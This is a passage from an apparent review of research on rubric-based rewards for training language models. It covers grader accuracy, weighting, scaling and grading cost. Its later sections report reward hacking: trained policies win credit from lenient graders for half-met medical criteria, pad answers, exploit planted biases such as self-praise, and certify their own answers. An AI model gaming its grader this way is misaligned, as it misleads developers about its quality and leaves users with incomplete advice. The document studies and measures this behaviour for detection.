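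Nobody can do this for 155,000 criteria that each apply to one prompt. Researchers could label a sample and estimate the average error, but they couldn't correct the grader's instructions criterion by criterion. The 2025 papers tested scores for whole answers instead. Viswanathan and colleagues used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Their checklist scores favored the better answer in 90 percent of ordinary chat pairs and 81 percent of hard ones. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether graders preferred physician-approved answers to deliberately altered copies.

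Such tests show that the scores track quality on the kinds of answers in the test set. Reinforcement learning can produce very different answers, because it favors whatever the grader overrates. Without labels for each criterion, scores should rise fastest where the grader is most lenient, and developers would have no easy way to distinguish those gains from real improvement. RIFL is the exception, because Meta had experts' verdicts on individual criteria.

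### Fitting the weights

Weights are hard to carry over when criteria are written for individual prompts. OpenAI could estimate a weight for judgmental language because the same proposition applied to thousands of ranked answers. A criterion requiring about 150 mEq of bicarbonate applies to one prompt, so there is almost no data for fitting its weight. Fitting also requires answers already ranked by quality. The safety policy determined that ranking automatically, but answers to a medical question don't come with one.

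In OpenAI's experiments, a medium-sized policy trained with the fitted weights refused about 6 percent of safe requests. With weights set by hand, it refused 10 percent, or 12 percent when the researchers made those weights ten times larger. (These figures assume that two column headings in the paper's appendix are swapped, as its text implies.) With the smaller hand-set weights, only 3 percent of hard refusals were in the ideal style, compared with 77 percent with the fitted weights, probably because the smaller weights were too weak to outweigh the helpfulness reward model.

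That competition disappears when there is no reward model, so the later methods had less need to fit weights. The remaining risk is that easy criteria count for too much. Gunjal and colleagues assigned weights that give four Optional criteria a total of 1.2, more than the 1.0 for one Essential criterion. A policy might therefore learn to meet easy Optional criteria and skip a harder Essential one. Their results suggest the effect is small, since removing the importance labels didn't lower the policy's score.

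Researchers could also fit weights for general rubrics, because the same four grades of criterion recur in every prompt. They would fit one weight per grade to pairs of better and worse answers. Gaebler and colleagues did something similar with their 89 recurring criteria, using language models' rankings of candidate answers. They list Rule-Based Rewards among the methods with hand-set weights, but OpenAI fitted the weights in its main experiments, so their work largely revives an earlier component.

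Fitting also had the drawback that the weights rewarded sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, because the rankings favored it. The researchers could see this in the weights and correct it, which would be much harder with an ordinary reward model. But they used the reward only to choose the best existing answers for the policy to imitate. Reinforcement learning would optimize the policy more strongly for whatever such weights reward.

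### Classes and the second reward

Without OpenAI's classes, general training should sometimes reinforce answers with a serious fault, as in the aspirin example.

Classes are harder to use for long answers because few long answers are perfect. Suppose a policy meets each of seven criteria 60 percent of the time, independently. Only 2.8 percent of its answers would meet all seven, and nearly two-thirds of groups of 16 answers would contain no perfect one. An all-or-nothing reward would give every answer in those groups a zero, so they would provide GRPO with no training signal. RIFL uses an all-or-nothing reward anyway. Rubicon's veto is a compromise because only certain failures cancel the reward. For medical answers, a veto on dangerous advice would keep the most important of OpenAI's classes, disallowed content, without requiring every answer to be perfect.

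The helpfulness reward model, unlike the other components, would have been easy to carry over, but researchers left it out because they presented rubrics as an alternative to reward models and their biases. OpenAI's policy did only slightly worse on safety prompts without it, but the propositions already covered most of what matters in a refusal. A rubric covers much less of what matters in an essay, so coherence and tone could get worse while the rubric score rises. Asking the grader for one overall rating, as Gunjal and colleagues also did, might limit this, because the grader can then consider qualities the rubric leaves out.

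A proper test would have to account for how these components depend on each other. The fixed list let researchers reuse the grader's labels and fit the weights, and the reward model made the size of the weights important. The test could use HealthBench, because its 34 consensus criteria recur across thousands of conversations and already have physicians' verdicts. Researchers could build the full safety design around those criteria, train a policy with it, and then remove one component at a time.

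## What improves when rubrics, graders and data are scaled up?

Developers can scale up rubric training by using a larger grader, more or harder criteria, more prompts, longer runs or a larger policy. Researchers have measured the effect of each, mostly in separate experiments on fairly small models.

### Larger graders

For OpenAI's safety propositions, a larger grader was clearly more accurate. Mu and colleagues tested four sizes on their 518 hand-labeled answers.

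| Grader | Training compute compared with the largest | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.0% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The smallest grader was right less than half the time. When the researchers trained a medium-sized policy with each grader, larger graders reduced over-refusal and left safety about the same. Refusal style was good with the smaller graders, worse with the mid-sized ones and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that a weak grader mainly encourages refusal, so the policy learns to refuse well, while a somewhat better grader teaches the policy to refuse less often but can't yet recognize good style.

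Rubrics can partly make up for a small grader. Gunjal and colleagues trained medical policies with four graders, which scored answers using either a rubric or a plain rating. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader, the policy scored 26.7 when trained with the rubric and 22.0 with the plain rating. The rubric's gain was 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Among the policies trained with rubrics, the one using the smallest Qwen grader scored higher than those using the two larger Qwen models, so these results don't show a steady benefit from grader size. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance.

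*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared graders' judgments with human judgments on 940 criteria. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.58 for a 7-billion-parameter grader and 0.74 for one with 30 billion parameters. Graders with 120 and 235 billion parameters did little better, and kappa never exceeded 0.80. The researchers conclude that size matters little above 30 billion parameters. Their training results support this less clearly, because graders that agreed with people about equally often produced policies with different scores. A policy trained with the 30-billion-parameter grader scored 62.3 on HealthBench, while policies trained with the two larger graders scored 66.2 and 66.4.

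### Reading a verdict from inside a small model

A small model's internal activations may contain more information about an answer than its written verdict shows. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes. The model reads the prompt, the answer and one criterion. A simple linear classifier then uses the model's activations at the last token, rather than a written verdict, to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The researchers trained the classifier with GPT-4o's verdicts as labels and left the model unchanged.

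A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's written verdicts on science rubrics agreed with GPT-4o's at a macro-F1 of 0.44, while a probe on the same model reached 0.84. Xie and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, changing only the grader, and used GPT-4o to score the results.

| Grader | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.232 |
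| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The probe that agreed best with GPT-4o trained the worst policy of the five. The two columns aren't perfectly matched, because the agreement scores come from probes fitted to more answers than the probes used in training. Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger probes scored too many answers near the maximum, which would leave GRPO little to learn from even if the verdicts were right.

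The 1.7-billion-parameter probe used 2.3 hours of grading time, compared with 25 hours for the 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts. The whole run was only about a fifth shorter, because grading ran in parallel and other steps also took time.

The probes had one advantage in this comparison, because GPT-4o both supplied their training labels and scored the final policies. The grader with written verdicts wasn't trained on GPT-4o's labels. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases. They didn't compare it with the policy trained on written verdicts, so only GPT-4o's scores show that the small probe beat the larger grader.

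### More criteria, and harder ones

Adding rubrics is less straightforward than enlarging a grader. Huang and colleagues gained little from adding rubrics indiscriminately, but they also found that relying on a single rubric made exploitation more likely. They give no figures for either finding, though they tested each set of rubrics before adding it to Rubicon's training.

Extra criteria may not help if they are too easy. If all the answers in a group state when to seek emergency care, GRPO can't use that criterion to distinguish between them. RubricHub, a dataset of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics, is meant to solve this with harder, automatically generated criteria.

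Li and colleagues give several language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, a prompt, an answer to it and a set of principles for good rubrics, such as that each criterion should test only one thing. The models write candidate criteria, which a model then merges into a base rubric, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. In the last stage, "difficulty evolution", a model studies two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for qualities that make an answer exceptional but that the base rubric misses. For the fever question, two strong answers might both mention emergency care, but only one might list warning signs such as a stiff neck or trouble breathing. A new criterion could then require specific signs.

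The finished rubrics average more than 30 criteria per prompt in medicine and writing. Even strong models have room to improve on them, since Qwen3-235B earns only about 60% of the available score.

The researchers measured each stage by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on medical prompts.

| Rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, with no special method | 60.9 | 71.7 |
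| With sample answers and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With several models' criteria merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With difficulty evolution | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Difficulty evolution added 1.2 points on HealthBench and 3.9 on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark. In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues had used and replaced only the rubrics, which raised the policy's HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. This is good evidence that better rubrics matter, but the new rubrics came from newer and stronger models than the originals. Training on RubricHub's own prompts with plain GPT-5.1 rubrics already gave a score of 60.9, so the choice of model to write the rubrics may explain much of the gain.

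Adding more criteria can also lower performance if the grader can't judge them accurately. Adding criteria that penalize mistakes lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which Li and colleagues attribute to the grader's low accuracy on those criteria.

The paper's full method adds a stage before reinforcement learning. GPT-5.1 writes six answers to each prompt, and the policy learns to imitate the one that scores highest on the rubric. The table compares the final model with the base model, Qwen's own chat version (without its reasoning mode) and OpenAI's GPT-5.

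| Benchmark | Base | Full method | Qwen's chat version | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 22.8 | 69.3 | 46.7 | 67.2 |
| IFBench | 16.4 | 51.4 | 28.2 | 37.8 |
| Arena-Hard V2 | 5.2 | 74.4 | 21.0 | 72.5 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 36.0 | 70.4 | 64.6 | 84.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.8 | 58.5 | 51.1 | 85.7 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that the small model beats GPT-5 on HealthBench, but it is still 27 points behind on GPQA-Diamond, so it has not caught up in scientific knowledge. The scores in the "full method" column also come from different models. The researchers ran reinforcement learning separately for medicine, instruction following, writing, science and chat, so one policy scored 69.3 on HealthBench and another scored 51.4 on IFBench. The results therefore don't show that one policy can learn from all these rubrics at once. Huang and colleagues ran into the seesaw effect when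 they tried to combine different kinds of training in one policy.

### How much data is enough

Graders seem to need little data. Xie and colleagues' small probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.805 with labels from 100 questions and 0.834 with labels from 1,000. In *CDRRM* (2026), a model that uses rubrics to predict which of two answers people prefer stopped improving after about 3,000 training examples, though the researchers tried up to 20,000. They suggest that an explicit rubric makes judging easier to learn.

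There is less evidence for policies. Rubicon used only about 5,000 examples, but Huang and colleagues don't show how the results change with more. In OpenAI's experiments, training on a larger share of the safety prompts improved refusal style the most and made the policy safer, but slightly increased over-refusal. Li and colleagues found that generating more candidate answers for the imitation stage also helps. Using the rubric to choose from 12 answers, instead of generating just one, raised the HealthBench score of a policy trained only by imitation from 43.6 to 48.8.

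### The cost of grading

Grading can take far longer than training. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the DPO training took about three hours on eight H100 GPUs. Grading the answers beforehand took 92 hours on the same hardware, because the 72-billion-parameter grader scored every criterion 25 times. Grading took 72 hours with 10 scores per criterion, 40 hours with five, and 32 hours with three.

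Using five scores instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half. Results on IFEval and InFoBench stayed about the same, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent, with significant losses on constraints about content and situation. Checklist training had helped most with content constraints, so the faster version loses part of the method's main benefit. The researchers suggest that noisy scores are good enough for most constraints but not for difficult or ambiguous ones.

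Another way to save compute is to grade fewer criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52 and 81 percent of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, got the same verdict for every answer in a group. Under the usual weighted average, those verdicts don't affect how GRPO ranks the answers. But it is hard to know which criteria these are before grading them.

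### Predicting which criteria are worth grading

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it describes how a student's ability affects the chance of answering each question correctly. Yazdani and colleagues treat answers as the students and criteria as the questions. The probability that answer i meets criterion j is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\bigl(a_j\,(z_i - b_j)\bigr)$$

Here z_i is the overall quality of the answer, and b_j is the criterion's difficulty, meaning the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting it. The discrimination, a_j, sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A small network predicts a_j and b_j from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and continues to train on the grader's verdicts as the policy changes.

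After collecting some verdicts, the method finds the quality z_i that best explains them and uses it as the reward. It starts by assuming that most answers are near average, which keeps a few verdicts from producing an extreme estimate. Two answers with the same number of points can receive different rewards if they met different criteria.

The same model shows which criterion to grade next. Fisher information measures how much a verdict is expected to reveal about quality:

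$$I_j(z_i) = a_j^2\,\frac{\varphi(u_{ij})^2}{P_{ij}\,(1-P_{ij})}, \qquad u_{ij} = a_j\,(z_i - b_j)$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve. Suppose the answers to the fever question all have quality 0. The dosing criterion has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, so each answer has a 50 percent chance of meeting it, and its information is 0.64. The criterion about fluids and rest has difficulty −2 and the same discrimination. About 98 percent of answers would meet it, and its information is only 0.13. The method would grade the dosing first, update its estimates of quality, and choose again until it had used up its grading budget.

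Yazdani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy on four datasets, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. The table shows the average percentage of criteria that the trained policies met.

| Reward | Share of criteria graded | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | All | 73.4 |
| Weighted average | Half, chosen at random | 71.1 |
| Item response, fixed network | All | 74.6 |
| Item response, updated network | All | 75.1 |

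Using only half the criteria, chosen for how informative they were, the item-response method came within 0.1 points of the ordinary weighted average with full grading. On the medical and science datasets, this cut grading time by about 49 percent and total time per training step by 24 to 29 percent. But the method lost the 1.2-point advantage it had with full grading.

The gain in quality didn't carry over to other policy models. With full grading, the method scored 0.2 points below the weighted average on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 0.1 above it on Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from a single training run, so the reduction in grading is the more convincing finding.

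The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, and Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need more than one. It could also miss rare but dangerous answers. If 98 percent of answers avoid recommending aspirin, that criterion is as uninformative as the one about fluids, so the method would probably leave it ungraded on a tight budget. A developer could avoid this by always grading the safety criteria.

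### Adding one criterion at a time

Training for longer doesn't help if the policy stops improving after a few hundred steps. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write fiction against a fixed rubric. The reward kept rising, but the quality of the stories leveled off early.

They then trained policies on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. Each policy kept improving on its criterion, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. This result supports Huang and colleagues' warning about relying on a single rubric and suggests switching to a new criterion before the decline begins.

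Rubric Curriculum RL starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the other four have 1/8 each. The grader is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It compares the answers in pairs, and an answer's score on a criterion is the share of the other answers it beats. The method relies on the model being better at recognizing a good story than at writing one, and needs no stronger grader.

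With this method, the policy kept improving past 1,000 steps. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, the policy's stories were preferred to the original model's 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for fixed-rubric training. Three professional annotators also preferred the policy's stories in 70.5 percent of comparisons with the original model's. Their preference is stronger evidence of better writing than model judgments alone.

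Most of the FictionBench gain seems to come from comparing answers in pairs. Pairwise grading with the full rubric from the start reached 69.6 percent, while adding criteria gradually without pairwise grading reached 55.7 percent. On HealthBench, adding criteria gradually mattered more. It raised the score by 13.4 points without pairwise grading and 14.6 with it, compared with 8.3 for fixed-rubric training. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to check, so a grader can score them reliably without comparing answers.

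Their HealthBench policy, which used 13 general criteria, slightly outperformed a policy that gained 13.5 points from training on prompt-specific rubrics. The researchers drew the 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the criteria suited the test well, as they did in *Health-SCORE*.

Pairwise grading requires many comparisons. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so grading them on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt, instead of 104 verdicts if each answer is graded separately. With 16 answers, it takes 1,560 comparisons instead of 208 verdicts. To reduce the number of comparisons, Motwani and colleagues propose tournaments in which each answer is compared with only some of the others.

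The method worked better on larger models. A trained policy beat its starting version 54.6 percent of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2 percent at 14 billion. Because the starting model is also the grader, both grew together, and the improvement could come from the larger policy, the larger grader or both. With a separate grader of fixed size, a stronger policy might instead get better at exploiting the grader's mistakes.

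### Whether there is a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements over a wide range, that predicts how performance changes with a quantity such as compute or data. Huang and colleagues ask whether combining a few examples with many rubrics could lead to a new scaling law for this stage of training. They leave this question open, and results from a single system trained on 5,000 examples aren't enough to answer it.

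These results don't establish a scaling law for rubric rewards. The accuracy of OpenAI's graders came closest to improving regularly with scale. Each tenfold increase in compute added roughly 8 to 12 percentage points, with smaller gains toward the top, but that estimate is based on four graders scoring fixed answers. Neither the refusal style of the policies OpenAI trained nor the scores of those Xie and colleagues trained improved steadily with grader size.

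Large commercial training runs cover a wider range of scales, but the documentation gaps that Shan and Shao noted make it hard to tell how much rubrics contributed to the finished models. Li and colleagues cite the technical reports of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as support for rubric-based evaluation, not as evidence of any effect of scale.

Researchers derived scaling laws for ordinary reward models in 2023. Motwani and colleagues point out that those laws describe how the reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers gets worse.

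## What happens when the grader misjudges a criterion?

A rubric reward, like a reward model's score, can rise while the answers get worse if the grader gives them credit for criteria they don't meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from such mistakes.

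### Two graders and a reference panel

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same. The weak grader is a realistic choice because it is cheap and Gunjal and colleagues had used it for Rubrics as Rewards.

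A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the policies' answers using the same rubrics and weights. The panel played no part in training. Any gap between the training score and the panel's score therefore comes from differences in the graders' verdicts.

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each grader's verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on answers to 1,000 prompts per subject. The percentages are shares of all criteria.

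| Grader | Subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

A grader's size alone is a poor guide to its accuracy. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrongly credited 37 percent of the medical criteria, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel about 90 percent of the time.

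### The exploitation rate

To separate real improvement from undeserved credit, the researchers tested each policy every 25 training steps on 300 held-out prompts and looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the grader credited at this test but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that all three panel models reject:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}(t)\,J_{ik}(t)}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}(t)}$$

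w_ik is the weight of criterion k for prompt i. N_ik(t) is 1 if the grader newly credits the criterion at test t, and J_ik(t) is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Each is 0 otherwise.

Suppose that at step 100 the grader credits the answer about a toddler's fever only for suggesting fluids and rest, which has a weight of 0.3. At step 125 it also credits the emergency signs (1.0) and the dosing by weight (0.7). The fluids and rest don't count because that credit isn't new. The panel accepts the emergency signs, but all three models reject the dosing because the answer only tells the parent to follow the label. The exploitation rate is 0.7/1.7, or 41 percent. The measure is cautious, because the rate would be zero if one panel model had accepted the dosing.

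| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The starting rate of 39 percent is mostly ordinary grader error, even though GPT-4o-mini agrees with the panel 83 percent of the time. The panel gave the untrained policy only about a quarter of the available medical score, so its answers meet roughly 25 of every 100 criteria. GPT-4o-mini misses about 7 of those 25 and wrongly credits about 10 of the other 75. As a result, 10 of its 28 credits, or 36 percent, are wrong before training begins. The rise from 39 to 65 percent is the evidence of reward hacking.

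Some of that rise may come from how the rate is defined. When a policy runs out of real improvements, chance errors make up a larger share of the new credits, even if the policy isn't exploiting the grader any more than before. But this can't explain the whole rise, because the answers eventually got worse on other measures.

### Gains that partly reverse

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, even though the training score kept climbing throughout. Training with the weak grader improved the policy overall, but the later part of the run made it slightly worse.

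HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provides a check from outside the panel. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on Qwen2.5 policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and found that these larger policies exploited the grader about as much as the original one. At all three sizes, the exploitation rate started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger policies earned higher scores from the panel.

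The decline can be much steeper. In *Rubric Dropout*, also partly from Scale AI, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and checked the answers on HealthBench-Hard every 20 steps. The score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72 percent, while the score from the reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then fell to about 28. In the science run, the reference score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46. By then every science answer ran to the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists.

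When the two graders disagreed, GPT-4o-mini was almost always the more lenient one. At step 600, it gave credit that Claude withheld on 41.5 percent of the medical criteria, and the reverse happened on only 2.5 percent. If the reference grader were only stricter, its scores would be lower from the start, but they wouldn't fall while the other grader's rose. A fall could still be misleading if the reference grader underrates the style that training produces.

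Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) at UC Berkeley found the same leniency in *Judging the Judges*. They had GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model each rate training answers from 1 to 5 against the same rubrics. The two models disagreed strongly on about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6 percent of those cases. One rubric required a clear statement that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. An answer arguing that overriding the refusal could be justified received 4.99 from GPT-4o-mini and 1.96 from the DeepSeek model.

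Yet a weak grader may do little harm in a short run. Liu and colleagues trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B, and the first scored slightly higher on HealthBench, 33.9 to 32.2. GPT-4o-mini also graded that benchmark. When a model from another company regraded the answers, the GPT-4o-mini policy fell to 30.8, but the researchers didn't regrade the GPT-OSS-120B policy, so it isn't clear which was better. Their runs also lasted only 100 steps and used one overall rating per answer. At step 100, the two medical policies at Scale AI were close too, at 0.255 and 0.266 on HealthBench.

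### How far to trust the panel

All the exploitation rates depend on a panel of language models. To test the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues collected experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject and scored every grader against them.

| Grader | Medicine (macro-F1) | Science (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
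| Panel, when unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

This supports the ranking of the two training graders. It doesn't show that the panel is more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the 15 to 28 percent of credits the panel rejected in the strong-grader runs may have been deserved. The experts also judged answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies trained against a grader.

The researchers trained only one policy per setting, so a late decline in any one run could be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to produce a similar rise in the exploitation rate in two subjects and at three policy sizes.

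### Three kinds of mistake

The four main runs produced 53,447 cases in which the grader gave a new credit and the whole panel rejected it. For each, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations, then wrote a sentence on why the check had failed, without mentioning the subject matter. The researchers clustered these sentences into three groups of roughly equal size. The examples here are invented.

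| Mistake | Criterion | What the answer contains | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | Gives a dose by weight and a daily maximum | A dose by weight, with no maximum | 36.0% |
| Treating implied content as stated | Tells the parent to seek emergency care if the child struggles to breathe | "Trouble breathing can be a sign of serious illness" | 34.6% |
| Accepting a related topic as the precise claim | States that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children | "Aspirin can upset a child's stomach" | 29.4% |

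In all three examples the answer is on the right subject, and a hurried reader might also give credit. In the most common pattern, which made up 33 percent of all cases, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. The grader made this mistake even though the grading instructions tell it to mark a criterion as met only if every part is met.

If a criterion requires both the dose and the daily maximum but the grader gives full credit for the dose alone, the policy gains no reward by adding the maximum. Adding it also takes extra words and risks an error. Over many training steps, the policy can learn to mention each topic without giving the required details.

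GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was similar for both graders and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of basic limits in checking rubrics rather than blind spots in one model. But both graders worked from the same rubrics, so the mix may largely reflect how many criteria have two parts or demand a precise claim. If so, better-written criteria would help. Viswanathan and colleagues required each checklist item to cover a single aspect of quality, and splitting the dosing criterion in two would prevent a response from getting credit for both halves when it meets only one. Splitting criteria would do little about mistakes involving implied content or related topics.

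Judging a single criterion is hard even when no policy is being optimized against the grader. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of 3,486 verdicts on instruction following, includes a hard subset on which GPT-4o was right only 56 percent of the time. Graders were more accurate when they reasoned before answering and when they judged each criterion separately instead of the whole checklist at once.

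### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes with and without access to the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy finds each of those answers in two situations, with the rubric in view and with only the user's prompt:

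$$\Delta = \text{average over answers } o \text{ of } \bigl[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o)\bigr]$$

Each ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Suppose the tokens of an answer average −0.5 with the rubric in context and −0.9 without it, so the gap is −0.4. If training raises the second number to −0.7 and leaves the first unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2, because the policy is now more likely to write that kind of answer without the rubric.

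The comparison is useful because the answers written with the rubric in view are good. In medicine, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy never got above 0.38 without the rubric. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could read the criteria, partly because many criteria state the fact the answer should contain. Learning to include such content moves a policy closer to these answers, while learning to get credit for a criterion by meeting only half of it should not.

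In every run, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with a correlation of 0.91 or more. This is weaker evidence in the strong-grader runs, where both measures kept improving. The weak-grader runs are a better test because the gap stopped closing midway and then leveled off or widened. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's score peaking. The training score peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time.

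Across the three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was narrowest lost at most 0.13 percent in panel reward compared with the best checkpoint, while stopping at the highest training score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 percent. The difference is modest in these runs but would be larger in a run that collapsed the way the science run in *Rubric Dropout* did. The researchers also checked whether the gap merely tracked length. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak grader and 2.8 times under the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing in the weak-grader run.

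Because the measure uses the rubric to define a good answer, it can show that a policy is getting credit for criteria it doesn't meet, but not that the rubric omits something important.

### Planting a bias in the grader

With a real grader, nobody knows in advance which mistakes a policy will exploit, and it may exploit several at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by introducing a known mistake. In their test environment, CHERRL, one grader scores the answer against its rubric, and another checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, which earns a bonus of 0.5. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers track the two scores separately, so they can see exactly when the two scores diverge.

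Qwen3-4B was trained with four planted biases on each of two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following prompts. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. In the other two, the policy never found the bonus for a warm tone on VerInstruct or for a set format on HealthBench, probably because such answers are rare there.

The onset in the table is the step at which the bonus had opened a clear gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does, so a value below 1 means good answers had the feature less often than poor ones.

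| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy finds a bias sooner when the feature tends to accompany good answers, since ordinary training then makes the feature more common. Within each dataset, the order in which the policy found the biases fits this explanation perfectly, although six runs is a small sample. Self-praise came last in both datasets. In Meta's instruction-following runs, however, the policy began certifying its own answers early, so the timing must also depend on the grader and the prompts. A larger bonus also led the policy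 to find a bias sooner. On HealthBench, it found the bias toward particular words at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

Once a policy had found a bias, it usually exploited it quickly. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the rewarded words rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, whatever the size of the bonus, probably because it is hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the format 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent of the time.

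The self-praise bias was the slowest to appear and did the most damage. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. With the other two biases that took hold on HealthBench, the final scores were 43.2 and 44.4, so most of the gain from training was lost.

### Finding the onset from training logs

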